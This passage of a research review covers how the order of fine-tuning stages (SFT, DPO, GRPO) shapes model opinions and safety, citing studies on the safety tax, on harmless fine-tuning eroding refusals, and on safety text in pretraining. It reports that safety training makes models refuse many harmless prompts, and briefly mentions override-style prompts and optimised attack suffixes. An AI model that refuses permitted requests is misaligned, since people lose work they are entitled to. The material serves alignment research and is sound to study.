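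| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Range across the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT → DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT → GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

Training with DPO and then GRPO amplified the imbalance about a third as much as the reverse order, and amplified it less in eight of the nine combinations. On Qwen3-8B, however, going directly from SFT to GRPO amplified it less than DPO followed by GRPO did for all three pairs of groups.

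The imbalanced data always came in the last stage, so swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method trained on it. The results therefore measure how strongly each method responds to imbalanced data after the other has trained on balanced data.

Liu and colleagues repeated the party affiliation runs with two more seeds, for three in total. The gap between the two three-stage paths was 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 12 on Qwen3-8B, several times the variation between seeds. On OLMo-2-7B the gap was 4 points, less than the variation between seeds.

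Some of the amplification comes from how it is measured. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 0.6 on every question would match the data exactly, but it would choose that answer every time and score 100%. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all after SFT, but did not disappear. They warn that the measure used may also change the ranking of the paths. Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the amplification.

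### Why GRPO stops learning when all the answers agree

GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. On these survey questions, that happens whenever all eight answers choose the same option, whether that option earns a high or a low reward.

All eight answers agree more often when the model is more confident. By Aphale and Liu's formula, if a question has two options, all eight answers agree less than 1% of the time when each option has a probability of 0.5, 43% when one has 0.9, and 92% when one has 0.99. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the likelier option even more likely. A probability of 0.9 becomes about 0.96, so all eight answers agree 71% of the time.

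After training on balanced data, the models' confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain). Part of this higher confidence may come from the small β of 0.1, which multiplies small imbalances by ten in the formula above. With 25 rewordings per question, an exactly even split is impossible, and a 14 to 11 split would push the model towards a probability of 0.92 for the majority answer if training reached the minimum of the loss. A model can therefore lean strongly towards one group on some questions and the other group on the rest, and still look neutral on average.

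Liu and colleagues suggest that amplification may be low when GRPO comes last because the model's answers vary too little. DPO does not depend on varied samples, because its pairs are already written, so it responds strongly to the data even after GRPO. They did not count the groups without a signal or raise the sampling temperature, either of which would test the idea. If this explanation is right, amplification is low after DPO and then GRPO because the model learned little in the last stage, not because it copied the data more faithfully.

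### Removing an old preference

The next experiment supports that reading. Liu and colleagues trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic data, so their answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then tried to bring each version back to neutral by varying the mixture in the last stage of each path.

A second round of SFT made all 11 versions neutral when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, as expected from the first row of the earlier table. The same was true for 11 versions each of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

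DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. The Llama version trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic preferences, became neutral at 70%, and leaned Democratic at 80% and above. This is roughly consistent with the formula, in which data that are 70% Democratic can cancel a starting preference of almost 5,000 to 1 when β is 0.1.

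After GRPO, that model still leaned Republican even though only Democratic answers had been rewarded, presumably because it almost never produced a Democratic answer to reward. Liu and colleagues had turned off GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, so nothing in the objective kept the model from changing. Unlike DPO, which preserves old preferences through its reference model, GRPO can preserve them when the model no longer produces varied answers.

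The two three-stage paths were harder to correct. With DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 Qwen versions and 8 OLMo versions did not reach neutral with any final mixture. With GRPO and then DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. On Llama, DPO followed by GRPO depended most strongly on the starting preference, but the order that best preserves that preference differs between models. The models on these three-stage paths had also trained on the old mixture in two stages instead of one, which may partly explain why they were harder to correct.

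Even when the last stage reverses a model's preference, the change can be shallow. Liu and colleagues took models whose last stage had reversed their first preference and halved the parameter change from that stage. In a Republican-leaning Llama model that DPO had made Democratic, this flipped 94% of the Democratic answers back, compared with 38% when a second SFT stage had made the same change. When both stages had trained the same preference, it flipped almost none. The first preference also affected how models responded to prompts. An instruction to ignore the question and give the opposing answer flipped 39% of answers in two-stage models that had started neutral and become Democratic, compared with 14% in models that had leaned Democratic throughout.

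### What SFT contributes before preference training

The formula shows that DPO can shift the balance between two answers without requiring the model to write either one. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (*Balancing the Budget*, 2025) measured the consequences in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They split a fixed number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, between SFT and DPO in different proportions.

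Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more data, the best mixtures used more examples for DPO than for SFT. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT worked as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. But dropping SFT entirely hurt mathematics badly: using even a small share of the examples for SFT, less than 10%, raised scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20% compared with DPO alone.

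The reference model explains much of this. Before fine-tuning, the model often answered a mathematics question with a bare number, so the reference model gave worked solutions very low probability. The preference pairs came from a model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions, so both answers in a pair were usually in a style the original model rarely produced. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B wrote longer, often rambling answers, averaging 568 characters compared with 457 in the training data. After SFT on 1,000 examples and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, its answers averaged 446 characters and followed the required format.

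When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO without SFT, lowering β slightly improved the model's performance in mathematics, which fits the idea that keeping the model close to the reference was limiting it. Their results support OpenAI's advice to run some SFT before DPO. But they never ran DPO before SFT, so they did not measure the difference between the two orders. Developers can also alternate short rounds of the two methods.

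SFT shapes the opinions a model expresses as well as the format of its answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and then preference training, and classified their answers to 550 questions on contested topics as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. SFT on a different dataset made the model's answers more supportive.

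Preference training on two popular datasets then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which fits DPO, whose largest shift in their main results was 13 points. But "minimal" understates the shift under PPO, a form of RLHF, and SimPO, which resembles DPO without a reference model. On climate change, they raised support by 20 and 27 points. All these runs put SFT first, so they cannot show whether preference training would have set the model's opinions if it had come first.

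### When the last stage wins

The small changes may be due to the data as well as the order of training. In the two popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in style or length, so they contained little that could change the model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, which went against the model's leaning after SFT, the model moved only part of the way toward opposing it. PPO still changed almost nothing.

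The last stage therefore most reliably decides what the model prefers when that stage is SFT on the same questions as earlier training. This also fits the damage SFT did when it followed RLVR. A last round of DPO can reverse an earlier preference if its pairs clearly contradict that preference and outweigh what the reference model already learned. GRPO can reverse one only while the model still gives varied answers. An early preference is likely to survive if it came from a strong signal, like harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, or if later training rewards similar behaviour.

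A developer who wants to replace an opinion should use SFT, or DPO with lopsided data, since DPO on balanced data mostly preserves the old one. Most of this evidence comes from LoRA training on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the cleanest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

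## Should safety training come first, last or throughout?

The evidence favours repeating safety training throughout fine-tuning over doing it once at the start or end. One reasoning model lost about half its accuracy when refusal training came last. Another model had safety training first, and three rounds of harmless fine-tuning then cut its safety score by more than half. Either loss can be close to zero, depending on the training text, the method and the model. Most of these experiments varied something other than the timing of safety training, so they measure each loss better than the effect of order.

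### What refusal training costs when it comes last

An advantage of putting safety training last is that no later stage can undo it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model in this order, with reinforcement learning for reasoning first and then a second stage for helpfulness and harmlessness. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of that pipeline in *Safety Tax*. They started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ran five passes of SFT on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

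They did this with two sets of responses. In the first, every refusal followed the same short line of reasoning. The second was a sample from an existing dataset called SafeChain, in which a long chain of reasoning came before each answer. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that got a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier.

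| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoning training, then long reasoned responses | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The long responses lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues named this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax.

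Two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Training on short refusals lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. Training on long responses led to smaller drops, 1 point on one model and 8 on the other, partly because it changed the models' behaviour less. But it did little for safety. Harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1% on the first model and rose slightly on the second, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

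This experiment does not measure the order gap, because Huang and colleagues downloaded the reasoning models and never ran the reverse order, in which the original Qwen model would be trained on the same 1,000 refusals and then given the same reasoning training. The first two rows of the table suggest a risk in that order too. The original model already avoided harmful answers to most of the questions, and reasoning training undid much of that. The damage varied with the reasoning data, and the three reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60.4%, 50.7% and 29.5% of the questions. It is unknown whether the effect of 1,000 extra refusals would have survived the reasoning training.

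### Matching refusals to the model's own writing

Refusal examples usually come from another model or a human writer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that this unfamiliar text causes much of the safety tax. They asked the model to rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text when the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

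They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, by updating all its weights over five passes through the SFT data. The datasets were Huang and colleagues' short refusals, STAR-1, which has longer reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, which has reasoning that follows fixed steps to assess whether a request is harmful. In the table, reasoning is the average over four benchmarks, and safety is the average percentage of safe responses on three tests.

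| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| Short refusals | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning performance lost to the short refusals, but much less with STAR-1. Every model still ended at least 9 points below its starting score. The high safety scores also depend on the test. On a separate set of harmful questions, the model trained on R1-ACT gave harmful answers about 40% of the time with either version of the text.

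As Xie and colleagues increased the number of unmodified short refusals, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4. When they held the number of refusals at 600 and raised the share that were rewritten from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4. The models whose answers to mathematics problems differed most from the original model's also lost the most accuracy.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only on text it wrote itself. A frozen copy of the model writes refusals, helped by an added instruction that the request is harmful and should be refused. A classifier discards any unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. The copy also answers harmless prompts normally, and the model trains on those answers too.

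Their argument for this method rests on a short formula. Let p be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and let α be the probability that one of its responses passes the safety filter. For any set of target responses r that all pass the filter,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\Vert\, p^{+})$$

Here KL measures mismatch, and p⁺ is the original model's distribution restricted to the responses that pass. The first term applies to every safe target. The second term is zero only if the target is p⁺, which keeps the model's safe responses in their original proportions.

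Suppose a model complies with a harmful request half the time, refuses in one style with probability 0.4 and in another with probability 0.1. Training it to always refuse, in the same 4 to 1 ratio as its own refusals, gives a mismatch of log 2, or 0.69. Training it towards a teacher that always refuses in the rarer style gives a mismatch of log 10, or 2.30, for the same gain in safety. The added instruction can change the proportions of the model's refusals, which adds some mismatch. Lee and colleagues note that a small mismatch does not guarantee that reasoning will survive.

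Without the instruction, training did not improve safety on Qwen3-8B. In that version, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answered safely half the time would pass this test only 3% of the time, so the training data would consist mostly of requests the model already handled well.

The next table compares short refusals with the model's own refusals. The safety error is the average of four percentages: the rates of harmful responses on three tests and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

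| Model | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: short refusals | Reasoning: own refusals | Safety error: before | Safety error: short refusals | Safety error: own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 44.0 | 48.2 | 43.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 22.6 | 26.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
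| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 39.1 | 28.9 | 19.1 |

Training a model on its own refusals lowered its reasoning score by at most 1 point in this table, but it was not always the safest choice. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 lowered the safety error to 13.6 but also lowered the reasoning score by about 3 points.

Short refusals barely affected reasoning on the three larger Qwen3 models, whereas Xie and colleagues' model lost 39 points after training on them. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, while Xie and colleagues and Huang and colleagues changed all the weights. The models also differ, so the comparison is loose. Even with LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning when Lee and colleagues trained it on refusals from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size. This strongly supports the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage.

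Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning scores don't measure. After training on short refusals, Qwen3-4B refused 32.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 0.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6%. Xie and colleagues found the same problem with very small datasets. Ten examples raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3 to between 88.4 and 98.2, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests. But the resulting models answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless prompts, down from 100%.

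Safety training can also come last with little loss of reasoning ability when the method trains on the model's current answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO with a safety reward and on-policy distillation both reached a reasoning score of 45.7, slightly above the starting score. GRPO took 21 hours and on-policy distillation took 37, compared with about 3 for ThinkSafe. The model trained with on-policy distillation was about as safe as the one trained with ThinkSafe, and the GRPO model was less safe.

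### What harmless fine-tuning does to earlier safety training

If safety training comes first, every later round can weaken it. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developer had already trained for safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on medical questions, legal reasoning and code in turn, with 5,000 examples and three passes per domain. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias.

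The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after training on medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code, a total drop of 47.8 points. Refusals make up only a third of the score, so losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33 points. The model's truthfulness or its bias score must therefore have worsened too.

They then ran all six orders of the three domains, with five seeds for each. The table gives the final safety score for plain LoRA and for SafeAnchor, their method of protecting safety.

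| Order of domains | Plain LoRA | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine → law → code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Medicine → code → law | 44.9 | 84.7 |
| Law → medicine → code | 42.8 | 85.0 |
| Law → code → medicine | 40.5 | 83.9 |
| Code → medicine → law | 43.1 | 84.4 |
| Code → law → medicine | 41.3 | 84.1 |

With plain LoRA, the best and worst orders differed by 4.4 points, while every order lost at least 46 points. The number of rounds mattered much more than the order. Two further rounds, on finance and science, lowered the plain LoRA score to 32.7 and then 24.9.

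Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that order matters less than the seed, because scores vary less between orders than between single runs. That comparison understates the effect of order, since an average of five runs varies less than one run does. Seed noise alone should give the six plain LoRA averages a standard deviation of about 1.0. The actual figure is 1.6, which is borderline evidence for a small order effect. For SafeAnchor, both figures are about 0.5. Guo, Wu and Yiu also write that orders ending in code tend to score slightly lower, but in their results each method's two lowest scores come from the orders that end in medicine.

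SafeAnchor first uses gradients on 500 safety examples to find the few directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safety, about eight per layer. During each domain round, it removes most of each update's component along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's responses to the safety examples. With this protection, the average domain score was 61.4, slightly below the 62.7 for plain LoRA.

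In other experiments, the order of later tasks mattered more. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, then on medicine, mathematics and reading comprehension in different orders. They measured the attack success rate, here the percentage of 520 harmful requests that drew an unsafe response. O-LoRA in the table is a method that gives each task its own directions in the weights.

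| Method | Medicine → mathematics → reading | Reading → medicine → mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the data | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| EWC | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| O-LoRA | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Bach and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Training on a random fifth of the data scored 7.7 points higher than EWC in the first order but 2.7 points lower in the second. Noise may explain the reversal, because Bach and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between seeds for these two orders, and the two methods' scores varied by about 6 points in a related test.

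Their own method ranked first in both orders. It trains only on the examples in each batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. Most examples with very large gradients had target answers in a format unlike the model's own, the same mismatch that Xie and colleagues and Lee and colleagues blame for the safety tax.

This method ranked first in every order, but its scores may still have depended on the order. In the main experiment, which trained on mathematics, medicine and then reading, the attack success rate averaged over all four stages of training was 18.3 for this method, 31.9 for the random fifth and 40.2 for EWC. If the table's figures are also averages over all four stages, then changing the order changed every method's score a lot but the rankings only a little. Every order began with general instructions, so none tested that round in a later position.

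The loss of safety can be much smaller. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three small models on healthcare, law or finance, with three seeds. One model refused none of 200 harmful requests even before training, so its refusal rate could not fall. For the other two, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, training on ordinary domain data raised the share of harmful requests that they did not refuse by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. These models had one round of domain training instead of three, and Paramkusham counted only refusals, which may explain part of the difference from Llama-2-7B-Chat's 48-point loss.

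Measurement errors can easily exceed changes of this size. The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training had destroyed Llama 3.2 1B's safety, with the model failing to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The model had refused most of them, but the keyword search missed its refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. The corrected figure was 10.2%.

Some later training leaves safety intact, as when a strong harmlessness preference survived helpfulness training in Bhandari and colleagues' DPO experiments.

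### Training on safety throughout

The simplest way to train on safety throughout is to mix safety examples into every later round. Guo, Wu and Yiu tried this with 10% safety data in each domain. After three domains, the safety score was 64.8 with mixing and 43.6 with plain LoRA, but mixing lowered the average domain score by 1.8 points. After five domains, the safety scores were 50.9 with mixing and 24.9 without. Over the first three rounds, mixing slowed the loss of safety from about 16 points per round to about 9. Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar.

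A developer can also repeat safety training only when a test shows that the model refuses fewer harmful requests. After each domain, SafeAnchor tests refusals on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, the model trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data. This happened after three of the 15 domain rounds in one set of runs, and the refusal rate recovered each time. The tests and repairs added only 1.5 points to the final safety score. Most of the protection came from restricting the updates, which alone raised the score from 43.6 to 82.4.

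Paramkusham comes closer to comparing different positions for the safety data. All three small models had already been through their developers' own training, and Paramkusham added extra safety training after the domain round, during it, or in a separate adapter merged in afterwards. The changes below are for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with ordinary domain data, relative to domain training alone. A positive number means the models refused fewer harmful requests.

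| Extra safety training | Average change in requests not refused (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO after the domain round | 0.0 |
| SFT on safety data mixed with domain data | +13.1 |
| Separate safety adapter, merged in at half strength | +1.4 |

None of the three positions improved safety, and mixing safety training in throughout made it worse. But these results can't be used to rank the positions, because the training method and the amount and kind of data also differed. The DPO loss stayed at about 0.69 throughout training, so that stage taught the models almost nothing. In law and finance, the mixed runs used more than four times as much domain data as the other runs. Their results also varied widely between seeds. Three seeds of the same Gemma-2 2B run failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of requests.

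A more basic flaw is that Paramkusham took the safety data from the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, most of which are helpful answers, not refusals. An adapter trained on this data alone raised the percentage of requests that Gemma-2 2B did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. Mixing safety data throughout training can protect a model only if the data teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

A fair comparison would train copies of the same model on the same safety and capability data, with the safety examples placed before, after or among the capability examples. It would then measure reasoning, harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. Developers could also test a fourth position by putting safety-related text into pretraining. The one-parameter example gives some reason to expect that mixing the data would end in a compromise between safety and capability.

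Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mixed safety and capability within each update of reinforcement learning. After a short round of SFT on 100 safety examples, the model trains with GRPO on harmful requests, harmless requests and problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. Each kind of prompt has its own reward. Let g_s be the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient. If following g_s would make reasoning worse, the method replaces it with

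$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), their dot product is −1. The method removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning, leaving (0, 1). This protection is exact only for very small steps, because the method ignores the curvature of the reasoning loss.

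The table shows what each part contributed on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Safe responses are the percentage of safe replies to disguised harmful requests.

| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.6 | 30.1 | 99.2 |
| With reasoning data, without the gradient correction | 90.6 | 32.5 | 97.2 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 | 98.4 |

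Reinforcement learning on safety without reasoning data lowered the mathematics score by only 2 points, a much smaller drop than SFT on short refusals had caused in other models. Adding reasoning data and the gradient correction recovered those 2 points, but the coding score still ended 6 points below its starting value. Sun and colleagues say that the correction effectively eliminates the safety tax, which fits their mathematics results better than their coding results. They also applied the method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

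Including harmless requests in the mixture reduced unnecessary refusals. Without them, the trained 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. With them, it refused 22.3%, but its average percentage of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

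## Does earlier training change what later training can teach?

Earlier training can change what later training teaches, at least in models far smaller than current commercial ones. Two models can score almost the same after SFT and still respond differently to the same later training because they saw different text during pretraining. In the most direct test, the same DPO recipe lowered one model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the other's by 24.0. The difference shrinks as the text that differs between the models becomes a smaller share of their training.

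### Six copies that differ only in their last pretraining text

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text chosen with a different quality filter, discussion of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational articles. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

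Every copy then went through the same two stages, SFT and DPO. The SFT data included examples of refusing harmful requests, while the DPO data were 60,000 general preference pairs that did not target safety. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten set phrases appeared near its start, and a separate classifier gave the same result for 97% to 99% of answers.

After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered both copies' refusal rates. The table shows how many points each copy's rate fell on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds.

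| Test | Web-text copy | Safety-text copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety-text copy therefore ended with a refusal rate of about 64%, against 57% for the web-text copy, although it had started slightly lower. It lost 8.2 points less than the web-text copy, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds. A copy that skipped the extra 500 million tokens before SFT lost 37.8 points, so even ordinary web text reduced the loss somewhat.

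The content of the extra text mattered, but perhaps less clearly than the main result suggests. Mathematical pages and filtered web text protected the model no better than ordinary web text, and discussion of how AI should behave gave no consistent benefit. Synthetic educational articles helped on two of the three tests. After DPO, the copy trained on those articles did not differ significantly in overall refusal rate from the copy trained on safety text. With three seeds, the experiment cannot establish whether the protection needs safety text in particular.

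The same difference appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with GRPO and rewarded the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% correct, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text copy and only 6.1 in the safety-text copy. A second arithmetic task gave a similar result, as did DPO on Pythia-1B, where refusal fell 25.3 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy.

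The experiment does not show why the copies diverge. DPO moved their weights by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety-text copy did not simply resist the update. The copies may have refused by different margins, though Lu and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a model always gives the likelier of two answers, a refusal or a compliant reply. A model that gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.95 will both refuse every time. If later training lowers the log odds of refusing by 1 in both, the probabilities fall to 0.36 and 0.87, and only the first model stops refusing. A test that counts refusals would not detect the difference before the later training. The survey opinions in Liu and colleagues' experiments were shallow in a similar way, since halving the last parameter change often brought the old answers back.

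### The same safety text, first or last

Lu and colleagues tested whether the position of the safety text mattered by training two more copies, each on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. Both copies then had the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how much the refusal rate fell during DPO.

| Order of the two texts | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest (unsafe prompts) | Average |
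|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text → safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text → web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

Changing the order of the same data made a 15-point difference. The copy trained on safety text before web text lost at least as much refusal as the copy trained only on web text, so the web text seems to have cancelled the safety text's protection. This is a recency effect, except that it acts on how the model responds to training two stages later.

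The effect faded when the safety text made up a smaller share of the model's training. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between web text and safety text starting from later versions of the same model, always adding 500 million tokens. Some test prompts in these results also appear in the safety text, so the protection in the first row is slightly above the 8.2 points in the main comparison.

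| Earlier pretraining (tokens) | Extra text as a share of earlier pretraining | Protection from safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so the true value could easily be zero. Lu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of extra text from the 49-billion-token starting point. Five million tokens, about 0.01% of earlier training, did almost nothing, while 50 million, about 0.1%, had a clear effect. This supports the idea that the size of the extra text relative to earlier training matters. The 4-trillion-token model may also have had less room to improve, because it still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests after DPO with web text last. If the share is what matters, a developer with a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need between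 4 billion and 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the shares that worked at the earliest starting point.

The protection also has drawbacks. After DPO, the safety-text copy refused more harmless prompts that sounded risky, and it scored 0.9 points lower on average across four ability tests. A classifier that judged whether the answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between the two copies. The safety-text copy had kept a general habit of refusing rather than better judgement about which requests are dangerous.

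### When should safety data enter pretraining?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, instead varied when safety data entered pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until safety data was added, the models trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

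The safety data came from harmful web pages. Another language model rewrote some of them to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For some models, the harmful pages in the training data also contained a special marker at random positions, so that the models learned to predict the marker in harmful text.

In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The marker allows a second method, SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

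The best time to start safety data depended on how the answers were generated. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started it at 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning. Training only on filtered text did worst before instruction tuning. After further SFT on school mathematics, starting at 20% did best. With SafeBeam, starting at the outset did best at all three stages, except against attacks that added strings of text optimised to make the model comply. SafeBeam resisted those better in the models that had started at 20% or 60%.

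Sam and colleagues suggest that an early start helps SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn what the marker means. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the activations of models that had seen the marker from the start. For ordinary sampling, they suggest, but did not test, that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language.

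An earlier start also means more safety data in total. The mixture included safety data for 600 billion tokens when it was added from the outset, 480 billion when it was added 20% of the way through pretraining, and 240 billion when it was added at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that models with intermediate start times were often the safest, so the amount alone cannot explain the results. It could still be part of the explanation if more safety data helps but a very early start hurts. They also trained only one model for each setting. The spread they report for ordinary sampling comes from sampling answers repeatedly, so it does not include the variation between pretraining runs.

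These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text has to come last, because the timing study varied only when the safety data began, whereas Lu and colleagues varied only what came at the end. Every model in the timing study that received safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so none had the order that failed in the other study, with safety text first and a stretch of ordinary text after it. Starting safety data after an initial period of general text and continuing it to the end is consistent with both studies.

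The studies also measured different outcomes. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal DPO or GRPO removed, while Sam and colleagues counted harmful answers at several points, including after SFT on mathematics. Safety text made up 1% of training in Lu's study. In Sam's, it was mixed with other data through at least the last 40% of training. Neither study shows that the position it found best for safety text would also be best on the other's test.

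### Stories about AI that survive post-training

Pretraining can also shape the choices a model makes when it acts as an AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the AI behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. A third model was trained on ordinary data, and a fourth on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

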